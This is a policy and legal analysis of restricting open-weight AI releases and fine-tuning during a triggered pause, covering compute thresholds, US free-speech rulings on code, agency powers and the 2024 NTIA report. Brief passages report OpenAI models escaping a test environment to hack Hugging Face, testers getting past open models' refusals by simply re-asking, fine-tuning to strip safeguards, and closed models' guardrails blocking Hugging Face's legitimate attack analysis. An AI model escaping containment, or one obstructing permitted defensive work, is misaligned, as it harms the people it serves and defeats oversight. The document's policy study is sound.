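# Legal options for restricting new open-weight AI releases and fine-tuning during a pause

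## What a pause would have to stop, and whom the law could order

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published the trained parameters, or weights. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people use it through a website or programming interface. A developer can switch off a model that it hosts, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. A legal pause on open-weight AI therefore has to work mostly by restricting new releases and further training of models already in circulation.

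A model's weights are a very large set of numbers. They determine what the model outputs for a given input, and training sets their values using many examples, according to a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The weights are stored as a set of large files. Anyone with those files and suitable hardware has the model and needs nothing more from the company that made it.

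Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less computing than the original training took. Someone might fine-tune a model to teach it a language that the original data covered poorly, or to strip out its safeguards and distribute the altered model. NTIA describes both uses, and also lists ways to change a model without new data, such as merging several models into one. Merging is hardly training, so a rule based on training computation would tend to miss it.

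### Counting computation

Laws on AI often measure training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and training a large model can take 10^25 of them, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty begins. Engineers usually estimate the total like this:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about 2 operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more per parameter.

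Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13), or about 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2×10^19 FLOP, 150,000 times less. A compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses will miss nearly all fine-tuning, a problem that recurs in almost every law on the subject.

The formula is approximate. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those models only that fraction counts in the formula. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, also uses a lot of computation to generate the answers. These details don't change whether a model is over a threshold unless it is close to one.

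### What sets off a pause

A triggered pause is an industry-wide halt on specified AI work that begins when a defined event occurs, such as a developer finding that its model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI reported something close to such a finding on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), "critical" means that a model can find and build zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) without human help.

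OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, and wrote that it had also paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's. It did this under its own rules, and its announcement bound no other company. Ten days later, its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the launch of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai prompted the warning. A government that wanted an industry-wide pause would have had to deal with Z.ai as well as OpenAI.

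### Old copies, new releases and fine-tuning

Copies that are already public are the hardest to restrict. NTIA states that developers who release weights cannot rescind access to them. Hugging Face, the best-known host (a service that stores and distributes weights), can take a model down, but people who already have it can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another. No single party controls the distribution, so an order to take the file down would have had no obvious recipient.

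A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026 under a US export-control order and restored them on 1 July. Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to withdraw it, detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge and control who has access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists these among the abilities a developer gives up in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

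NTIA points out, however, that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. An order to those data centres could make a big public model harder to use at scale. It would fall far short of a recall, because the files would survive on private disks.

New releases are much easier to stop. One company holds the files until it publishes them, so an order to that company can be enough if it arrives before then.

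The law could in principle forbid new fine-tuning runs, even on models that have already been released. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because fine-tuning is cheap and the people doing it are scattered and often anonymous.

A common reason for restricting fine-tuning is that it can remove safeguards, and AISI agrees that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some public models, though, have few safeguards to remove. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also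 found DeepSeek's refusals easy to get past. For models like these, the stronger reason to restrict fine-tuning is that it can add skill, which could push a public model from just below a danger threshold to above it.

### Whom an order could address

Until it publishes the weights, the original developer has more control than anyone else, because it decides whether to release them at all. After publication, it still controls its next version and any copy it hosts. It can also release the weights under a licence that limits their use, though NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

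A host controls a model's download page and therefore much of its visibility. GitHub, which hosts software code, told NTIA that even publicly posted material is obscure by default, and that wide availability depends on platforms. If that's right, removing a model from a major host would keep it from many casual users but do little to stop anyone determined to find it. A host can also refuse to carry fine-tuned versions, so it is one of the few firms to which a single order can affect thousands of fine-tuners.

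Cloud providers, which rent out chips, can see how much hardware a customer uses and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer is doing with it. They are therefore well placed to notice a huge training run but could easily miss a small one. They cannot detect or stop training on hardware that the developer owns.

The fine-tuner, whom EU guidance calls a "downstream modifier", controls the new training run and decides whether to publish the result. Publishing a fine-tuned model is a new release, so an order against new releases could cover it if the drafters included fine-tuned models.

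The last group is users, who run a copy of a model and may never alter it. They don't need a vendor's permission for each use, as an episode from July 2026 shows. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no vendor could block the work, and did in hours what would usually take days. A criminal with the same files has the same freedom, and a pause that covered users would remove it for both.

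### How long a pause could leave open models alone

A pause would have to cover more than the leading closed developers, because open models are months behind, not years. In its July 2026 report, AISI estimated that leading open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber skills. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

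The institute takes an open model, finds the closed model that performs about equally well, and counts the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, a corporate network of about 20 machines, takes 32 steps to complete and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months.

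AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, since it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The estimate covers only cyber skills, and it may slightly overstate the gap because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

Other measurements give similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber, but that it matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on overall ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026.

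In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap for cyber at six to seven months. Most of the apparent widening arises because they count back from the day of writing, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some time. GLM-5.3 launched in August, about five months after the March model it outscored.

Individual models vary more than these averages suggest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared release dates on a general index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

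If closed developers stopped at the level that tripped the threshold while open developers kept up their recent pace, then on AISI's figures a model of about equal cyber skill would be free to download four to seven months after the closed one's release. A pause of a few weeks could probably leave open models alone, but a year-long pause could not, because the capability that caused the alarm would be permanently public before it ended. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would match the unusually large jump in cyber skill that closed models made in April 2026. By late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities to build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier.

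The window could be longer for two reasons. First, these studies measure from a closed model's public release, but, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A trigger like the Astra finding comes before release, so a government might have some extra weeks. Second, distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) may explain part of open developers' pace, and a pause could cut off the supply of new models to copy. How much that would slow them is disputed. Uren cites two observers, one of them at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation contributes as much as its critics say.

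Legislatures rarely pass a contested statute within the time available, which is two months on a cautious estimate and seven on a generous one. In practice, a government would have to use powers it already held when the trigger came.

### Four cases

A legal rule can stop one of these people without affecting another, so concrete examples help. The running times below assume that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a fair figure for a modern data-centre chip.

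- Case A: a US developer is about to publish the weights of a model that took 5×10^25 FLOP to train. That is 10,000 chips running for nearly five months. The developer is a known company within reach of US courts, and the files are still in its hands. Amazon (2026) made a release of this general kind on 1 December, when it published Ergo with fully open weights.

- Case B: a start-up fine-tunes a public 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which takes about 4×10^19 FLOP. Eight rented chips could finish in under four hours. Nobody but the start-up need know that it happened.

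- Case C: a firm adds 4×10^24 FLOP of training to a public model that originally took 10^25. This is also fine-tuning, on a scale nearly 100,000 times that of case B and equal to 40% of the original training. It would occupy 10,000 chips for about twelve days, and a cloud provider could hardly fail to notice.

- Case D: a Chinese developer is about to publish a near-frontier model. Washington and Brussels may have no direct hold on the company, and the time for action is short. Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 only about ten days before the date it had set for releasing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then released them under the permissive MIT licence.

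## US court rulings on publishing code since the 1990s, and whether they protect model weights

If the US developer in case A were ordered not to publish its weights, it would probably challenge the order in court as a violation of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so the best guides are a few rulings by federal appeals courts. Each of those courts binds only the lower federal courts in its own region.

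A judge would first ask whether the First Amendment covers model weights. If it does, the government can still win, but how strong a justification it needs depends on the kind of restriction.

### How good a reason the government needs

Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts little more speech than it has to. Governments usually lose under this test, but the US government won in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without making the government prove that either group in the case was about to attack. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that releasing a dangerous open model would raise the same worry,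 that it gives resources to people who may use them for violence.

Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that limits speech only as a side effect, such as a cap on the volume of outdoor concerts. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, but it doesn't have to choose the least restrictive means. Courts have accepted interests as ordinary as highway safety and saving energy, so preventing AI-assisted attacks should easily qualify.

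A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified study of the Vietnam War and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that, to justify a restraint, publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government won a rare victory in 1979, when a district court barred The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published the material. A pause order against a single AI developer could become pointless in the same way if a rival released an equally capable model.

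Licensing schemes, in which people must get permission before they publish, have a better record. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made cinemas submit films to a board of censors. From that ruling and related ones, Mark and Scher draw four safeguards that a licensing scheme needs:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
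- access to a court that can review a refusal
- a burden on the government to justify the refusal, so that the applicant needn't prove the speech harmless.

A content-neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech can omit most of these, but the Supreme Court still expects clear standards to guide officials.

The simplest pause, "Nobody may publish weights until further notice," would fail the listed requirements because it contains no standard and no date for a decision. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment does protect AI models, an outright moratorium comes dangerously close to a classic prior restraint. Making it temporary wouldn't solve this, because the Supreme Court has named temporary restraining orders among the classic examples. A safer design would require permission for each release, specify which test results lead to refusal and give officials a deadline. Z.ai's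 two-week evaluation of GLM-5.3 suggests that the deadline could be short.

### Encryption code: Bernstein and Junger

In the 1990s the US government controlled strong encryption software as if it were a weapon, and exporting it, which included posting it online, required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper describing its method. The State Department refused permission for both (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Bernstein sued and won in the district court.

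The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, and lost again in May 1999, by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Fletcher (1999) held for the majority that the export rules amounted to a licensing scheme for publication. The majority relied on the difference between source code, the text that a programmer writes and other people can read, and object code, the version that a computer runs. It treated encryption source code as expression because cryptographers used it to explain ideas and check each other's work, but gave no opinion on object code.

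The scheme then failed because it lacked the safeguards above. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes Fletcher's objection that the government could restrain speech indefinitely "with no clear criteria for review". The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought encryption source code was a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

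In September 1999, the court in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (Hug, 1999). The government settled before the rehearing and let Bernstein post his work. People still cite the case for the slogan "code is speech", but the opinion has no legal force, even in California, where many of the leading US AI developers are based, so a judge there could borrow Fletcher's reasoning or ignore it.

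The Sixth Circuit went further in Junger v. Daley (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It said intermediate scrutiny applied and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

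Orin Kerr, a law professor, made an objection to Junger that has held up better than the ruling's reasoning. He pointed out that everything conveys information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, and robbing a bank can teach people how to rob one. If conveying information were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover nearly all conduct.

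### DVD decryption: Universal v. Corley

Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) concerned a program that bypassed the copy protection on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted the program's source and object code online. Film studios sued him under a federal copyright law that forbids trafficking in such tools.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, distinguished three ways a programmer might communicate through code, based on who receives the message. Commands to a computer are never protected speech, but what a program conveys to an ordinary user sometimes is. Because code shared with another programmer can convey information to a human being, the court presumed that the First Amendment covered it, in source or object form.

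The court still ruled against Corley. It used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law as applied to him, because the law targeted the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt DVDs, not what the code told other programmers. This is probably the most useful of the older rulings for a government defending a pause, because it suggests that a publisher may lose even if the court agrees that code is speech.

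### Printable guns: the Defense Distributed cases

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. In 2013, the State Department told it to take files down under arms-export rules. The company challenged this in court, and the courts declined to suspend the restrictions while the case went on. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that the dispute ended in a settlement, but the company's legal troubles continued.

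In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a letter threatening legal action unless, by 1 August, it stopped publishing the files for use by New Jersey residents. The files were off the website by 31 July. That November the state legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey without a gun manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and blocks New Jersey residents without a federal licence.

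The lawsuit over these measures took more than seven years to produce an appeals ruling on free speech, largely because the parties fought over whether it belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The court agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to assume that it does (Krause, 2026). Anyone claiming this protection must show that the particular use being restricted involves expressing ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, gets no protection.

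To tell the difference, a judge should look at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause rejected Junger's comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use, and writing one doesn't by itself make anything happen.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint described its files too vaguely. It listed file formats without explaining what each did, and it mixed gun designs with text files about firearms law, which the statute didn't forbid. The company had declined the district court's offer to let it add detail. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether gun designs are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) presented the ruling as a partial gain for technology companies because it affirms that code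 can be protected speech.

The court also rejected a claim that the New Jersey law was too vague. The law covers a narrow class of digital instructions with a specific function, programming a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. A jury can decide, as a question of fact, whether a file does that. A ban on publishing "dangerous weights" would be much easier to attack as vague than a ban on weights that exceed a set score on a named hacking test.

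Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further signs of expressiveness. It argues that the Third Circuit has split from other appeals courts on this question. New Jersey first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). As of 2 December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case. The Court's request suggests that at least one justice is interested, although the Court turns down most petitions.

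### The argument over weights

None of these cases involved an AI model, but most of the obvious facts about case A favour the government under Krause's factors. The weights are numbers for a computer to process, people mostly use them by running them, and they exist to make a model work.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, reached a similar conclusion two years before the ruling. He printed the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone with basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't get any meaning from reading the weights. He argues that people exchange weights to make machines perform inference (apply a model to an input), not to tell each other ideas. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add that a law against sharing dangerous weights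 restricts them because of what they do. They say courts have repeatedly upheld such laws even for source code, which is far more expressive.

In Corley, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covered object code that programmers share with each other, even though few people can read object code. That weakens the argument that model weights are unprotected because people cannot read them. Researchers also study weights directly to find out how models work. A university that published a model for that purpose could give a court facts that Defense Distributed never supplied, though this would be harder for a company releasing a commercial product.

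Rozenshtein makes an exception for someone who releases weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, though he expects the government would still win under something like intermediate scrutiny. He also concedes that people may have a right to use AI models, just as the government couldn't ban a video game because its object code isn't speech. But he argued in 2024 that most users rely on closed or cloud-hosted models and don't need the weights. That argument would be less convincing during a triggered pause, when the government might have restricted the hosted models too. It also applies poorly to a user like Hugging Face, which needed an open model to investigate the July attack.

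Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that language models should be protected as speech. He describes a model as a body of data that represents an enormous collection of human speech, with developers choosing what goes into the collection and how much weight each part gets. He relies on Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about social media moderation, in which the Supreme Court treated presenting a curated collection of other people's speech as expressive activity, even where algorithms do the curating. Paradis reasons that if both the collected speech and its selection are protected, the resulting model should be too.

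Paradis replies to the objection that nobody can read weights by saying that nobody can read the pits on a CD-ROM or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either. He also denies that speech has to contain a definite message, since the First Amendment protects instrumental music, which doesn't contain one. He argues that weights carry a point of view because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.

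The comparison with a CD-ROM is imperfect. A disc decodes into a particular song or text that somebody chose to publish, whereas a model's weights can produce countless outputs, many of which contradict each other and none of which the developer has read in advance. Paradis acknowledges this difference but says that existing doctrine gives no reason to treat it as important. That was a fair reply in July 2024, but the Third Circuit has since made First Amendment coverage depend on what code communicates and to whom, so the difference now matters at least within that court's jurisdiction.

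Curation is his better argument, and it would be strong against a law dictating which viewpoints developers train on. It has less force against an order based on a model's ability to break into computer networks, because the developer could still select any political or literary material it likes. Some of the relevant skill may also come from reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, which is hard to describe as compiling other people's speech.

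Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in AI development but not the weights. Engineers write training code in Python, discuss it with each other and teach it in graduate courses, so it resembles Bernstein's program, while weights are closer to object code. Paradis thinks weights have the stronger protection, because he regards them as pure speech and algorithms as instructions, which usually get only intermediate scrutiny. If Mark and Scher are right, a pause confined to weights would be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, but one that also banned sharing training methods could well be struck down.

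Their analysis is less settled than this summary suggests. Mark, then a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did most of the work under Scher's supervision at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On its page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute calls the analysis a starting point in a field outside its expertise.

They also see a risk in the safety tests. A court might apply strict scrutiny to a test that checks whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon, because the test examines the content of the model's text. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated network is easier to defend as a test of conduct, although the model still acts by producing text. A pause that began with a cyber finding, like OpenAI's on Astra, would therefore probably be easier to defend. It would also rest on better evidence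 than Mark and Scher had in September 2025, when they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI destruction.

The argument that the First Amendment doesn't protect weights looks stronger, at least where the government acts because of a model's measured capability. But no court has ruled on the question, and the Supreme Court may soon change the test. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This seems right, because the protections would require officials to gather evidence and decide quickly, which they should do in an emergency anyway, and the regime could then survive however courts decide that question.

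### Banning publication and banning fine-tuning

A ban on fine-tuning should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing weights, because publishing sends something to other people and fine-tuning need not. Someone who fine-tunes a model on rented chips and keeps the result is giving commands to a computer, which the Second Circuit said in Corley is never protected speech. If a court agreed, the government would need only a rational reason for the ban, and the rules on prior restraint wouldn't apply.

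New Jersey's gun law similarly makes it one crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence and another to distribute the files. Defense Distributed challenged the ban on distributing files on free-speech grounds, and the printing ban under the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The Second Amendment challenge failed because nobody involved said they had tried to print a gun and been prevented.

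Paradis's theory would weaken this distinction. He argues that strict scrutiny applies to rules on creating and compiling speech as well as rules on distributing it. Fine-tuning can involve more deliberate human selection than the original training, since the start-up in case B might pick its 100 million tokens document by document. If the start-up were teaching a model a neglected language or a religious tradition, a judge could well see a ban as a burden on expression. The firm in case C would have a weaker claim if its additional training were mostly automated practice at coding tasks.

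A fine-tuning ban has a further limit that doesn't depend on Paradis. The government could forbid people to run the training but would have little power to stop them from explaining how. Bernstein's paper on Snuffle is the obvious parallel, and Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect AI research in universities and probably in companies. Instructions for removing safeguards or adding skills would therefore keep circulating during a pause. Stopping a fine-tuner from publishing the altered weights would also be a restriction on publication and would raise all the arguments above.

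### Whether an agency already has the power

A pause that satisfies the First Amendment can still fail if the agency that ordered it lacked authority. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorise the Environmental Protection Agency to make so large a change to the energy market as pushing electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves and no longer defer to an agency's reading.

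Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a licensing scheme for AI, which attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024. They found no existing agency with the necessary power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act lets the president give defence contracts priority, prevent the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. If read broadly, it might also let him tell cloud providers to refuse customers the government hadn't vetted. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies, and it is a poor fit for restricting weights, which anyone can copy at no cost.

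They conclude that Congress must pass a new law making clear that the agency's power extends to open-weight releases, even if the law doesn't mention them by name.

In June, the Commerce Department used existing export controls, not a new AI statute, to make Anthropic withdraw its models. An agency can evidently act before disputes about its authority are resolved, at least against a company that complies. Export controls are harder to apply to open weights because US export rules generally exempt published material, with exceptions for some encryption software and gun files.

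Even a new statute might not work quickly. Before a major rule takes effect, the White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing the draft. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can spend another 90 days reviewing the final text. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take up to 240 days, or about eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. By then, on AISI's figures, open models could have caught up on cyber skills.

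An agency can skip public comment on rules that concern military or foreign affairs, or when it has "good cause", such as an emergency. Congress can also exempt a rule from White House review, as Mark and Scher recommend. An agency that used these shortcuts would still have to defend its criteria in court as reasoned and consistent, which is much easier if it has written and tested them before the trigger.

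## The 2024 NTIA report: monitor open models, do not restrict them yet

The US government began its most thorough attempt to work out such criteria for open models on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers Congress has already given them. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand reports from AI developers, and he told NTIA to study whether the government should restrict open weights.

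### What Biden's order required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) focused mainly on "dual-use foundation models". These have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, work in many contexts and perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, evading human control through deception, and making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

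A model also qualified if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. Built-in safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, did not exempt it.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their weights from theft, and how their models did in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce chose other criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in under twelve days.

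No case in this report whose size is known would have reached the general threshold. The US developer in case A used 5×10^25 FLOP, half the threshold. The firm in case C would reach only 1.4×10^25, even counting the original training, and the start-up in case B would be far below that. A company above the threshold had to hand over information, but it could still lawfully publish the weights after reporting alarming test results.

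### What counts as extra risk

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) came out on 30 July, after a public consultation that drew 332 comments. The agency based its analysis on marginal risk, the extra risk that open weights add to what people already face from closed models and other technology. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

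- Open dual-use models create more of it than closed ones do.
- Dual-use models create more of it than smaller AI models or ordinary tools such as search engines.
- Future releases would add to the risk from models that are already public.

Few risks clearly met all three in 2024. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. It was unsure about hacking, partly because criminals could already download free attack tools and might not bother to switch to AI models.

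The third condition creates a problem for a pause because each release weakens the case for blocking the next one. If the Chinese developer in case D publishes first, the US developer in case A can argue that its own equally capable model adds almost no danger. NTIA partly anticipated this and warned that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another, but it gave no rule for deciding when a second release should still be blocked.

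The same comparison works better for fine-tuning. Training a public model on a neglected language adds no hacking risk, but training that enables it to build attacks it couldn't build before clearly does. NTIA's test would support a rule about dangerous skills much more readily than a ban on all fine-tuning.

The agency also admitted that its scope was too narrow. It left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA therefore recommended filtering models first by size and training computation, then considering factors such as training data, measured abilities and number of users.

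### The three options

The first option was to restrict access to model weights. The government could ban publication, license the firms that receive weights, or require a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks. It could also decide who may fine-tune a model. Supporters argued that this would keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile states. But NTIA expected restrictions to slow safety research, make advanced models harder to scrutinise and push investment and talent abroad. Other countries could still publish their own models, and some commenters thought the First Amendment protected publishing weights.

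Under the second option, the government would monitor open and closed models and build the capacity to respond. This would give it time to hire experts, allow narrower restrictions later and preserve the benefits of openness in the meantime. But it would be expensive and burden small companies, and it might expose trade secrets. If done badly, it would use up public money without reducing the risk much.

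The third option was to leave open models alone or promote them, for example through subsidies and government purchasing. NTIA thought this would help small businesses and academics most and impose the least regulation. But the government would know less about emerging dangers, and anyone from foreign states to amateurs could get new hacking or biological tools.

NTIA recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them yet. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions in 2024, or to rule them out for the future.

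### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA wanted officials to list specific risks and, for each one, choose warning signs, thresholds and possible responses in advance. They would then collect evidence, compare it with the thresholds and act if necessary. Officials would watch closed models for early warning, because open models tend to gain the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". It also recommended criteria for choosing which models should be tested before their weights become public. This recommendation is the part of the report most useful for a pause.

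An appendix shows how this might work for a weapon. Officials would ask how much expertise a person needs, even with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If the job requires a doctorate and the supplier is lightly regulated, the recommendation in the sample table is to do nothing. If an average person could do it with materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the only response listed is to restrict models. In many cases in between, officials could restrict the materials instead.

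NTIA offered the table only as an illustration, and it doesn't carry over well to hacking. An attacker with a capable model needs only a computer and a target, so there is no specialist supplier to regulate. Officials would have to restrict the model or get defenders to fix their software faster.

When a threshold is crossed, the government would consider restrictions if the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The mildest version would block publication of the weights but allow public access to a hosted model, and the harshest would block both. The government could also require platforms not to host restricted weights. NTIA wanted significant evidence before any restriction, and a check on whether action elsewhere, such as better spam filters or controls on materials, would work better. It mentioned export law as one possible source of authority but didn't examine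 the legal questions in detail.

NTIA acknowledged that its evidence, which came from models that were already public, provided relatively little insight into future releases. Testing also can't reveal every use people will find for a model. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. It also said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

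### Whether a developer's finding would be enough

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra, a closed model that may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, is the kind of early warning NTIA had in mind. Automated hacking was also one of the three dangers in Biden's definition. An open model with the same ability would meet the marginal-risk test too, because it would do more than existing hacking tools, its developer couldn't withdraw it, and nothing equally capable would yet be public.

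OpenAI's finding was that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, which is weaker than showing that Astra had them. Officials would also have to show that a particular open model was close to the same level, and weigh the benefits to defenders. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack is evidence of those benefits. NTIA's process also depends on the government choosing thresholds beforehand. Without them, the argument over what counts as dangerous would begin on the day of the trigger.

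A finding like OpenAI's would probably justify briefly delaying the release of new open models that score near the danger level while they are tested. It wouldn't by itself justify stopping every open release, and it would be an even weaker reason for a general halt on fine-tuning, since most fine-tuning adds no dangerous capabilities.

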